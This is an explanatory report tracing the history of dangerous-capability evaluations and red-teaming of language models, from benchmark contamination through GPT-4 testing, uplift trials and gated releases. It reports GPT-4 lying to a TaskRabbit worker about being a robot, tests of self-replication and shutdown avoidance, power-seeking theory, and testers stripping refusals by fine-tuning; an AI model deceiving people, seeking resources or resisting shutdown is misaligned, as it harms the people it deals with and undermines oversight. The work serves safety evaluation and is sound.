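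Reciting the canary string alone is weaker evidence, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions that contain no test questions. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce it. Google filters by the text of the test questions rather than by canary string, and a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method. It can catch questions copied without the string, but only from tests that Google has thought to include. A string can protect a test the developer has never heard of, so using both methods would be safer.

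Other benchmarks have since adopted canary strings, and many include BIG-bench's string so that existing filters will catch them. If a dangerous-capability test leaked into training data, it would tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is. That is the safer error, but it could still lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, or hide a real difference between two models that had seen different amounts of the test.

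### Saturation and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

In 2022, researchers created a harder version of BIG-bench, called BIG-Bench Hard, from 23 of its tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models were scoring above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by 2025.

Kazemi and colleagues found that BIG-Bench Hard was easier than it looked. Eight of its 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those problems right. Some problems also had shortcuts. In one task on shapes, the answer was always "triangle" if the drawing instructions contained three straight lines.

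They replaced each task with a harder one in a similar area and kept revising until two Google models both scored below 70%. The best general-purpose model then averaged 23.9%, and the best reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, averaged 54.2%. Their harmonic means, which give heavy weight to the worst results, were 9.8% and 44.8%. For example, scores of 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. In September 2026, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still described the best models' scores on the new set as modest.

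Making the questions harder does not make clear what a general score means. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that such scores do not measure general competence or predict performance in many real uses. They cite an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline did not offer, a failure that no general benchmark would have predicted. They want experts in each field to define specific tasks and limits, with fresh test cases each time. Dangerous-capability evaluations need much the same approach, with specialists in biology or computer security choosing the tasks.

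### The six features in the capability suites

MMLU and BIG-bench had no threat model because they were not designed to study attackers. They compared models with people, which does not measure uplift. A model that scores below the average human rater may still help a novice, and one that beats experts on an exam may add little to what a search engine provides.

Evaluators mostly relied on a few examples in the prompt to elicit capabilities. Wei and colleagues showed that this could miss much of what a model could do. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only at around 100 billion parameters, so a technique that failed on a small model might work on a larger one. Neither MMLU nor BIG-bench set a threshold or influenced a release decision.

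Outsiders were more involved. University researchers ran MMLU on GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and people from 132 institutions wrote tasks for BIG-bench. But outsiders could not query PaLM, so Schaeffer and colleagues had to work from published results for that model. They rescored LaMDA's BIG-bench outputs because Google had made those available.

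## The first dangerous-capability evaluations and what they drew on, 2022 to 2023

In early 2022, researchers at Anthropic began asking what capabilities a model might have that its developer had never thought to test. A year later, outside testers checked whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers or help someone build a weapon. Some of the people involved in these tests had worked on the earlier misuse studies, though their papers credit that work unevenly.

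### Abilities that nobody has looked for

A language model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power, so a company can estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that particular skills do not follow such a curve. They compared the average error to a seasonal average, and a single skill to one day's weather.

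The researchers warned that harmful abilities might appear suddenly in larger models, as the harmless ones in their examples had. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the full model 80%. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Schaeffer and colleagues later weakened the arithmetic example by rescoring GPT-3's results.

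They also argue that, even without sudden jumps, a skill may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it, because people can type anything into a language model. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play, but players found that they could steer the game to any subject and so use GPT-3's full abilities.

As an experiment, the researchers had language models predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, though they thought nobody should use a language model for this task. They used records from a Florida county and compared their models with COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for this purpose. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time and COMPAS 66%. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was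 1.92.

Ganguli and colleagues were troubled both by the bias and by the model's ability to do the task at all. Dangerous-capability evaluations similarly test whether a model can do something harmful, although the harm in this case would be unjust decisions rather than mass casualties. The researchers chose a task whose dangers were already well known, so the experiment could not show how to find a danger that nobody suspects.

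Outsiders would struggle to check the largest language models. Models that anyone could freely download had up to 20 billion parameters, while companies had announced models with 100 to 530 billion. Academics could usually reach the larger ones only through company-controlled APIs.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Later in 2022 Anthropic published a much larger version of the exercise that Facebook's researchers had run with BlenderBot. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 Americans to make an AI assistant behave badly and collected 38,961 attacks. After each message, workers saw two replies, which gave them two chances per turn, and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

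The researchers tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions:

- a plain model, which saw one example conversation
- a model prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the two that a second model, trained on the workers' choices, scored as least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the weights to earn higher scores from that second model

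Rejection sampling resisted red-teaming best at every model size, though often because the model gave evasive answers. To see why it is so effective, suppose that each of the 16 replies has an independent 50% chance of being harmful and that the scoring is perfect. Because the worker is shown the two least harmful replies, a harmful one appears only if at least 15 of the 16 are harmful, or about once in 3,900 times. The true protection was weaker, since real replies to the same prompt resemble one another and real scoring is imperfect. A criminal who had the weights could also reverse the procedure and keep the most harmful of the 16.

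The study's main finding on model size was that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no trend. This needs some caution because the trend appeared in the harmlessness scores, which RLHF had explicitly trained the models to maximise. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size, but they were not very reliable. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 attacks, their agreement with one another and the original worker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

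For severe harm, the study's failures were more instructive than its results. Some workers asked for instructions for making a bomb or an illegal drug, and Ganguli and colleagues realised that they and the workers might not be able to tell whether the answers were any good. They had asked workers to rate how actionable the replies were, which is close to asking whether a reply would help a criminal, but the ratings showed no clear signal. Nobody tried to get malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. The researchers suggested bringing in organisations with specialist knowledge. In 2023 Anthropic turned to red-teaming for biological risks, which it described that July.

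Ethan Perez had led DeepMind's automated red-teaming and co-authored Anthropic's crowdworker study. In December 2022, he and many of the same colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Shevlane and colleagues later cited it as a promising way to test a model's behaviour in far more situations than people could write by hand. But they warned that if a model states that it does not object to being shut down, this gives little evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent it. Model-written tests therefore extended the study of propensity more than the study of capability.

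### Experts and GPT-4

In August 2022 OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts to test it. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity and disinformation. They could judge technical answers in their own fields, which Anthropic's crowdworkers had found difficult. Most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that its selection favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

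OpenAI published the findings in March 2023 in a system card, a document describing a model's risks and safeguards. The card focused on an early version of GPT-4 with few safety measures, because that version showed the risks more clearly. This choice mattered for capability testing because tests show less of what a model can do once it has been trained to refuse requests.

The tests on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons used ordinary search engines as a baseline, which earlier red-teaming had lacked. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to the search engines and found that GPT-4 shortened research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had suggested comparing the time and expertise that people need with and without a model. OpenAI's tests gave a rough estimate of the time saved, for a much more serious harm.

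The evidence about expertise was weaker. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's information would most help people without scientific training, but its testers for these subjects were experts. A novice may follow a wrong answer that an expert can spot and ask about again. GPT-4's answers were often vague or wrong, especially when testers asked for several steps, so the results for novices and experts could differ greatly. The later uplift trials addressed this by giving the tasks to people with less training. OpenAI also pointed out that making a weapon takes more than information, and that materials and laboratory equipment are often hard to get.

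In cybersecurity, testers found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short programs and draft convincing phishing emails. It was poor at writing code to exploit the flaws, no better than existing tools at breaking into systems and moving around networks, and worse than those tools at finding new vulnerabilities. Two years earlier, OpenAI had compared Codex with conventional tools and reached much the same result.

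OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, and used the testers' findings to train the model to refuse more requests. It also asked professional forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, without having said beforehand what result would have delayed it. The first evaluations of severe harm thus had outside experts and a real baseline but, like the GPT-2 release, no stated threshold for delaying a launch.

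### Could GPT-4 survive on its own?

The GPT-4 system card describes a test of whether the model could spread without human help. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group working on keeping advanced AI under control, connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this system, running on a cloud computing service with a little money and an account for a language model's API, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust.

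ARC broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces and hiring people online. In one case GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 said it had poor eyesight. The episode shows that the model could produce a useful lie when a tester had set up the situation, but not that it could have run the whole operation.

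ARC found that the GPT-4 model it tested was ineffective at replicating itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge it. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of autonomous replication therefore rested partly on tests of a weaker model.

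ARC's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR, described a fuller version of the method in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The paper defined autonomous replication and adaptation as a model's ability, without help, to make money, buy computing power with it, install and improve copies of itself, and switch strategies when one fails. The definition leaves out theft of the model's weights, because someone else might steal or leak them.

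The researchers used 12 simpler tasks to test whether a system could survive alone on the internet. A system with that ability should complete most of the tasks, so one that fails most of them probably doesn't have it yet. The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude, and ran each on every task. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found a password in a set of files, two made a phone call through an online service, two found a figure on Wikipedia and one listed the most-read BBC articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a usable Bitcoin wallet and installing a language model on a rented server.

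The phishing run shows how the agents failed. Several steps were plausible on their own, but the attack as a whole was useless. The agent had to obtain a student's university password, with the student's consent and with a researcher intercepting any email. It researched a different person with the same name and wrote an invitation based on that person's interests. It then made an unconvincing copy of the login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site.

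The agent also refused ten times during this run, in about 6% of its actions. Each time, Kinniment and colleagues replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue, because they were testing ability rather than willingness. Facebook's researchers would have counted a polite refusal as a success for the chatbot, whereas Kinniment and colleagues treated it as an obstacle to measurement, which is perhaps the clearest practical difference between the two kinds of testing.

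The negative result has limits, most of which the researchers stated themselves. They ran each agent once per task, with the randomness in its word choice turned off, so an agent that would succeed in three of ten ordinary attempts could easily have failed. They did no fine-tuning and wrote that better software around the same models could produce more capable agents. They also compared an early GPT-4 with the released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, and found that the released version completed a few more tasks. So safety training does not necessarily make a model less capable, and ARC's earlier lack of access to the final version may have mattered.

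"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" (2023) expressed confidence that casual users could not bring the models it tested close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning. It gave no such assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also tested them during training.

### A name and a definition

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung organised a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues drew on its discussions for their paper that May. By then ARC had tested GPT-4 and Claude, and Google DeepMind was developing a game called Make-me-say, in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

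The paper therefore partly describes work already in progress. Its larger contribution was to propose when to run such tests: on earlier and smaller models before a big training run, at intervals during training, before release and again afterwards. A worrying result could delay or stop training. Among the earlier misuse studies, only the hazard framework that Khlaaf and colleagues built around Codex had proposed this for a language model. As an example of an unnoticed ability, Shevlane and colleagues recalled that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much better it did when asked to reason step by step.

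The first dangerous-capability evaluations deliberately left out harm from models that do an important job badly, because existing accuracy tests were considered better suited to it. This excluded what Dinan and colleagues had called the impostor effect, such as unsafe medical advice, even though it was the part of the dialogue work most closely related to physical injury.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* called for developers to test their most advanced models, during training and immediately afterwards, for dangerous capabilities such as designing new biochemical weapons or persuading someone to commit a crime. It described the available methods as early-stage and less standardised than a regulator would want.

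### What the new papers cite

Citations in the new tests' papers give mixed evidence that the tests descended from the older work. For each paper, the table lists the main pre-2023 misuse studies, red-teaming papers and test suites it cites, and shows whether it also cites theoretical work on whether advanced AI would seek power.

| Earlier work | OpenAI on GPT-4 | Shevlane and colleagues | Kinniment and colleagues |
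|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse studies | The GPT-3 and Codex papers, and research on GPT-3 and disinformation | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and the Codex hazard framework | None |
| Red-teaming | Work by Perez on using one model to attack another | DeepMind's automated red-teaming | None |
| Broad test suites | BIG-bench and MMLU | HELM, a large suite from 2022, but neither BIG-bench nor MMLU | BIG-bench, MMLU and HELM |
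| Theory of power-seeking | Yes, as the reason for ARC's tests | Yes, several papers | None |

Shevlane and colleagues do not cite OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, CTEC's study of extremist text, or any of Facebook's work on dialogue. They also omit Anthropic's crowdworker study, although Jack Clark co-wrote both that study and their paper, so a reference list may not be a reliable record of what its authors knew.

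Missing citations can also hide influence. Shevlane and colleagues recommend releasing a model gradually as evidence of its safety accumulates, which is very close to the staged release of GPT-2. They credit a 2022 OpenAI article on lessons about misuse, whose first author, Miles Brundage, had also co-written OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2. The idea probably reached them through the article or the people involved, so searching their citations for the 2019 report would miss the connection. Facebook's work on dialogue is also indirectly linked to theirs. They cite DeepMind's automated red team, which judged replies with a classifier trained on Facebook's conversations.

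The empty cells for ARC's report may also reflect missing citations rather than a lack of influence. Kinniment and colleagues cite no theory of power-seeking, but OpenAI had described ARC's first tests as an assessment of that risk. The standard prompt for one of the later agents also gives its ultimate goal as "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible".

Evaluators also withheld some of the record on purpose. Shevlane and colleagues advised them to be careful about publishing techniques that bring out dangerous abilities, since criminals could use them too. ARC's team did not publish the code for its agents.

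A citation does not prove influence. Kinniment and colleagues mention BIG-bench and MMLU mainly as examples of the short, self-contained tests they wanted to move away from. It is better evidence of influence when later work repeats a particular choice from earlier work. For instance, OpenAI reused an older test, RealToxicityPrompts, and reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. However, that test measures offensive language rather than a dangerous capability.

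### The people who worked on both

The career links are stronger than the citations.

| Person | Earlier work | Work in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the GPT-2 report, Codex | Testing of GPT-4 and its system card |
| Jack Clark | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the GPT-2 release | Anthropic's two studies, the paper on extreme risks |
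| Dario Amodei | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the GPT-2 and Codex papers | Anthropic's two studies |
| Amanda Askell | The GPT-3 paper | Anthropic's two studies |
| Elizabeth Barnes | The Codex paper | ARC's report on autonomous tasks |
| Ethan Perez | DeepMind's automated red-teaming | Anthropic's crowdworker study, model-written evaluations |

Deep Ganguli was the first author of both Anthropic studies, and he worked on both with Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who are listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper. The outside testers of GPT-4 included Andrew Lohn of CSET, which had studied GPT-3's use for disinformation, and Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU. Rowan Zellers, who had criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 from researchers, is also credited for work on evaluating GPT-4's ability to interpret images.

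Shared staff could have passed on a method, but the overlap doesn't show that they did. The field was small, and people who knew how to test large language models had few places to work. Barnes is one of dozens of authors on the Codex paper, so we can't tell from her authorship whether she worked on its security tests.

The evidence for direct inheritance is better where the same people used the same method. The Codex hazard framework had five authors, and four of them, Pamela Mishkin, Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Brundage, helped to test GPT-4 or write its system card. In both projects OpenAI asked whether the model improved on the tools that hackers already had. Published documents are unlikely to provide a much better case, and this one concerns a severe harm rather than rude chatbot replies.

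### Four accounts of the origin

Anthropic and OpenAI both presented their work as red-teaming. At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that their crowdworker study most resembled Facebook's, and they planned to compare their attacks with those from DeepMind's automated method. OpenAI's system card likewise presents its expert testing alongside earlier red-teaming of language models. This description fits Anthropic's study almost perfectly but fits the weapons tests less well, because the older red-teaming of chatbots offered no way to judge whether an answer would help a criminal. The misuse studies and the Codex analysis are closer precursors of the weapons tests.

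OpenAI gave a different origin for ARC's tests. It attributed its interest in power-seeking behaviour to the theory that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and that a system cannot reach its goal if someone turns it off. A capable system might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown even if nobody asked it to. ARC's choice of tasks follows fairly directly from this argument. The 2019 misuse studies always assumed a malicious person, but under this theory the model itself could be the source of the harm.

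The two origins overlapped somewhat. OpenAI's system card cites the same work by Perez both for using one model to red-team another and for evidence that existing models can identify power-seeking as a useful strategy. ARC's team also considered human misuse, since it wanted its definition to cover stolen models that criminals had fine-tuned. But nothing in the GPT-2 or dialogue work would have led someone to ask whether a model could rent a server and copy itself. The case for an origin in alignment research is much stronger for autonomy than for the other three.

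Security testing, the third candidate, supplied the name "red-teaming" and some of the staff, but most of the procedure came from elsewhere. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red-teaming should be a specialised branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, but this is more a claim about how the field should develop than about where it came from. OpenAI borrowed a definition of red-teaming that stresses the attacker's mindset, hired security experts to attack software with GPT-4's help, and traced the idea of self-replication to the Morris worm, a program that spread between computers in 1988. It also admitted that it used the term red-teaming differently from security specialists and was looking for clearer words. For advice on their crowdworker study, Anthropic's researchers interviewed specialists in trust and safety, who deal with abuse on online platforms.

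People may have reinvented parts of the method without knowing of the earlier versions. Majumdar and colleagues recall that few people in AI knew of red-teaming in late 2022, and Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they had worked "in isolation". But Ganguli and colleagues had reviewed the literature and were complaining about a lack of shared standards, so their case is poor evidence of reinvention. ARC's work is better evidence. Kinniment and colleagues compared their tasks to two tests of web-browsing agents that other researchers had published in 2023, and their own agents resembled Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in March 2023. None of these existed when researchers were testing GPT-2 and GPT-3, so ARC's team had no older method for testing such agents to copy.

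The source of the comparison between GPT-4 and search engines is harder to trace. The comparison addresses almost exactly the question about time and expertise in the GPT-2 report, and Brundage worked on both documents. But measuring how long a job takes with and without a tool is an obvious test, and the testers could easily have thought of it themselves.

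## Older methods in evaluations and releases from 2024 to 2026

When outside experts tested GPT-4 for weapons risks in 2022, the same people used both the model and the search engines they compared it with. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a controlled experiment on the same question. Other practices from the misuse studies of 2019 to 2021 also returned in stricter forms. Testers fine-tuned models as an attacker would, and companies released models in stages and specified the kind of attacker in their safety thresholds.

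### Uplift trials with a control group

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

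Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different biological agent, so that no participant would learn a complete method. Graders scored the written answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. GPT-4 did not save time, as each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes with or without it. This is hard to reconcile with earlier reports from GPT-4's testers that it sometimes saved them several hours, though these tasks were short enough that there was little time to save.

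None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If OpenAI counted all 50 combinations of measure, task and group, the threshold for each was 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone.

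OpenAI also doubted that significance was the right standard. Such corrections guard against false alarms, but missing a real danger could do far more harm. The study had only 25 people in each arm, so even before any correction, a one-sided test at the 5% level had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. In 2019 OpenAI had treated a small, uncertain difference between two GPT-2 models as reassuring. This time it concluded that GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats, but it could not say how large an improvement would matter.

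Written answers do not show whether a person can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions for tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

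The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### What the control group adds

Uplift is the share of people who succeed with a model minus the share who succeed without it. The GPT-2 studies measured something like the first share but did not measure the second.

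In Hong's cell-culture results, 69% of the novices with models learned to grow human cells, but so did 55% of those without them, so the first figure alone would overstate the models' effect. The estimated uplift is 13.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 29, so chance could account for it. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly larger and statistically significant.

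The control group also revealed a problem with asking people how useful a model is. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The result for the three core tasks is very uncertain. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.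 People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect for novices using the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. It provides less evidence about current models, which are much more capable, or about practised users. Two fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which would be serious obstacles for a real attacker.

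These experiments can be traced to earlier work through their citations, but only a short way back. Hong and colleagues name OpenAI's 2024 study among their predecessors. That study cites the GPT-4 system card and an earlier comparison of language models with other resources, but does not mention the GPT-2 studies. Steven Adler, who had helped organise the 2023 workshop on dangerous capabilities, co-wrote the OpenAI study, and its acknowledgements include Miles Brundage, who had co-written the GPT-2 report. But control groups are standard in medicine and psychology, so the idea need not have come from Adler or Brundage.

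### Fine-tuning a model as an attacker would

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could fine-tune them, so OpenAI studied potential misuse by fine-tuning its own model, as the Middlebury team had done with GPT-2, but assumed an attacker with much greater resources.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, who still could not train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser, and in computer security, using contests in which players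 break into prepared systems. They published only an outline of the method and kept the resulting models private.

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the human experts, so testing only the released version would have missed this capability. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training hardly helped in computer security, and no version of the model could get through the simulated networks without hints.

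OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that bore on the release:

- Could an attacker fine-tune the model to reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in computer security? OpenAI's internal advisory group concluded that it did not get there. The fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High.
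- Would the release make openly available models much more capable in biology? On most tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well.

Wallace and colleagues report that these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Their answer to the second question is probably cautious, because they did not fine-tune the rival models and so may have underestimated them. Their answer to the first is less certain because, as they acknowledge, a more skilled attacker might find better data or build better software around the model.

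They also warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could add up to a dangerous model. OpenAI's comparisons between sizes of GPT-2 had the same weakness. A fixed level such as High should prevent this, as long as someone can tell when a model has reached it.

Such testing matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, since the developer of a hosted model can control who fine-tunes it. Even so, Adler, who had by then left OpenAI, criticised the company's updated safety framework of April 2025 for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025), though he was glad that OpenAI had updated it.

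The work by Wallace and colleagues resembles the Middlebury study, but the documents don't show that it derives from it. Wallace and colleagues write that there was "little prior work on open-weight releases to take inspiration from", and they cite none of the GPT-2 misuse studies, though OpenAI had commissioned or published several of them. They almost certainly knew of research from that period, since Eric Wallace had led the 2019 work on trigger phrases that made GPT-2 produce racist text.

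### Access graded by user and safeguard

GPT-2's staged release gave everyone a small model, then a larger one. In April 2026 Anthropic instead limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong computer security skills. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company gave access only to a consortium of technology firms, through an initiative called Project Glasswing.

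Amazon's cloud service offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations on an approved list. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), companies critical to the internet and maintainers of widely used open-source software had priority, so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also published 244 pages on the model's capabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card without selling the model.

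OpenAI soon did something similar. Çelebi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* that the company was preparing at the end of April to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders".

Anthropic later widened access by splitting one model into two products. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is more widely available and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos. The safeguards made little difference on a test of scientific research, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

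OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with more than two levels of access. After delaying parts of the model's development and release, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a small group of testers would get the advanced security capabilities first, followed by others working on defence through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general release began with a limited set of organisations, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get the model within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

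| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos and Fable | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates one level from the next | Size of the model | Safeguards in risky fields | Safeguards, which vary with the user |
| Who gets the strongest version first | Selected research partners | Approved companies and software maintainers | A small group of testers |
| What the public gets | Eventually, the full weights | A version with safeguards | A version with safeguards |
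| Whether the developer can withdraw it | No | Yes | Yes |

Grading access by user suits a dual-use skill much better than grading it by model size. A smaller model would be worse at finding flaws for both defenders and attackers, but grading by user lets vetted defenders use the full model while strangers get refusals. Users can also lose access to a hosted model at short notice. Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 for a time because of US export controls, then restored it for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

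The drawback is that safety now depends on the safeguards holding. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its refusals on computer security, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. At Astra's rate, someone making ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI's additional filters and account monitoring are important. The safeguards also hinder honest users, and OpenAI expected them to do so more at launch than it ultimately wanted.

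The developers also decide who counts as a defender, much as OpenAI chose its own GPT-2 partners in 2019.

OpenAI's two accounts of the Astra release and Anthropic's page on Mythos don't mention GPT-2, though the idea of gradual release may have reached the companies indirectly, through Shevlane and colleagues' advice. These releases are closer in form to the central access licensing that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described in 2018.

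### Attackers in the current thresholds

OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers, from those with little skill to groups working for states. Its current High threshold for biology concerns the lowest tier. A model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI has committed to act when a model reaches this level.

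The word "meaningful" is imprecise. The 2024 experiment did not establish how much help would be dangerous, and developers may have to act before anyone knows. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High capability in biology and chemistry. That same summer, the novices in Hong's study got no measurable benefit from models on the core laboratory tasks. OpenAI's classification is compatible with that result if the company was being cautious.

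The Critical threshold for computer security involves no human actor. A model reaches it if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The 2019 tiers were based on which people had the skill to misuse a model. At the Critical level the model supplies that skill, so people in the lowest tier could in principle do what only those in the highest tier could do before.

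In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. Astra had scored 100% on a set of tasks that required turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, as had happened with BIG-bench and GPT-4, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did well on that one and found two unknown flaws during the test. Experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke through both.

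OpenAI planned its safeguards around two sources of harm: malicious users, and the model itself acting without permission. The 2019 tiers do not cover the second. The Codex hazard framework of 2022 is a closer match, because its worst ratings required a halt. OpenAI similarly paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, though the immediate cause was an incident involving other models. The main addition since Codex is a description, written in advance, of what a model must be able to do before its rating changes. *Path to Astra* refers only to the company's current framework, so the link to Codex is also only a resemblance, though a close one between documents from the same company.

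### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

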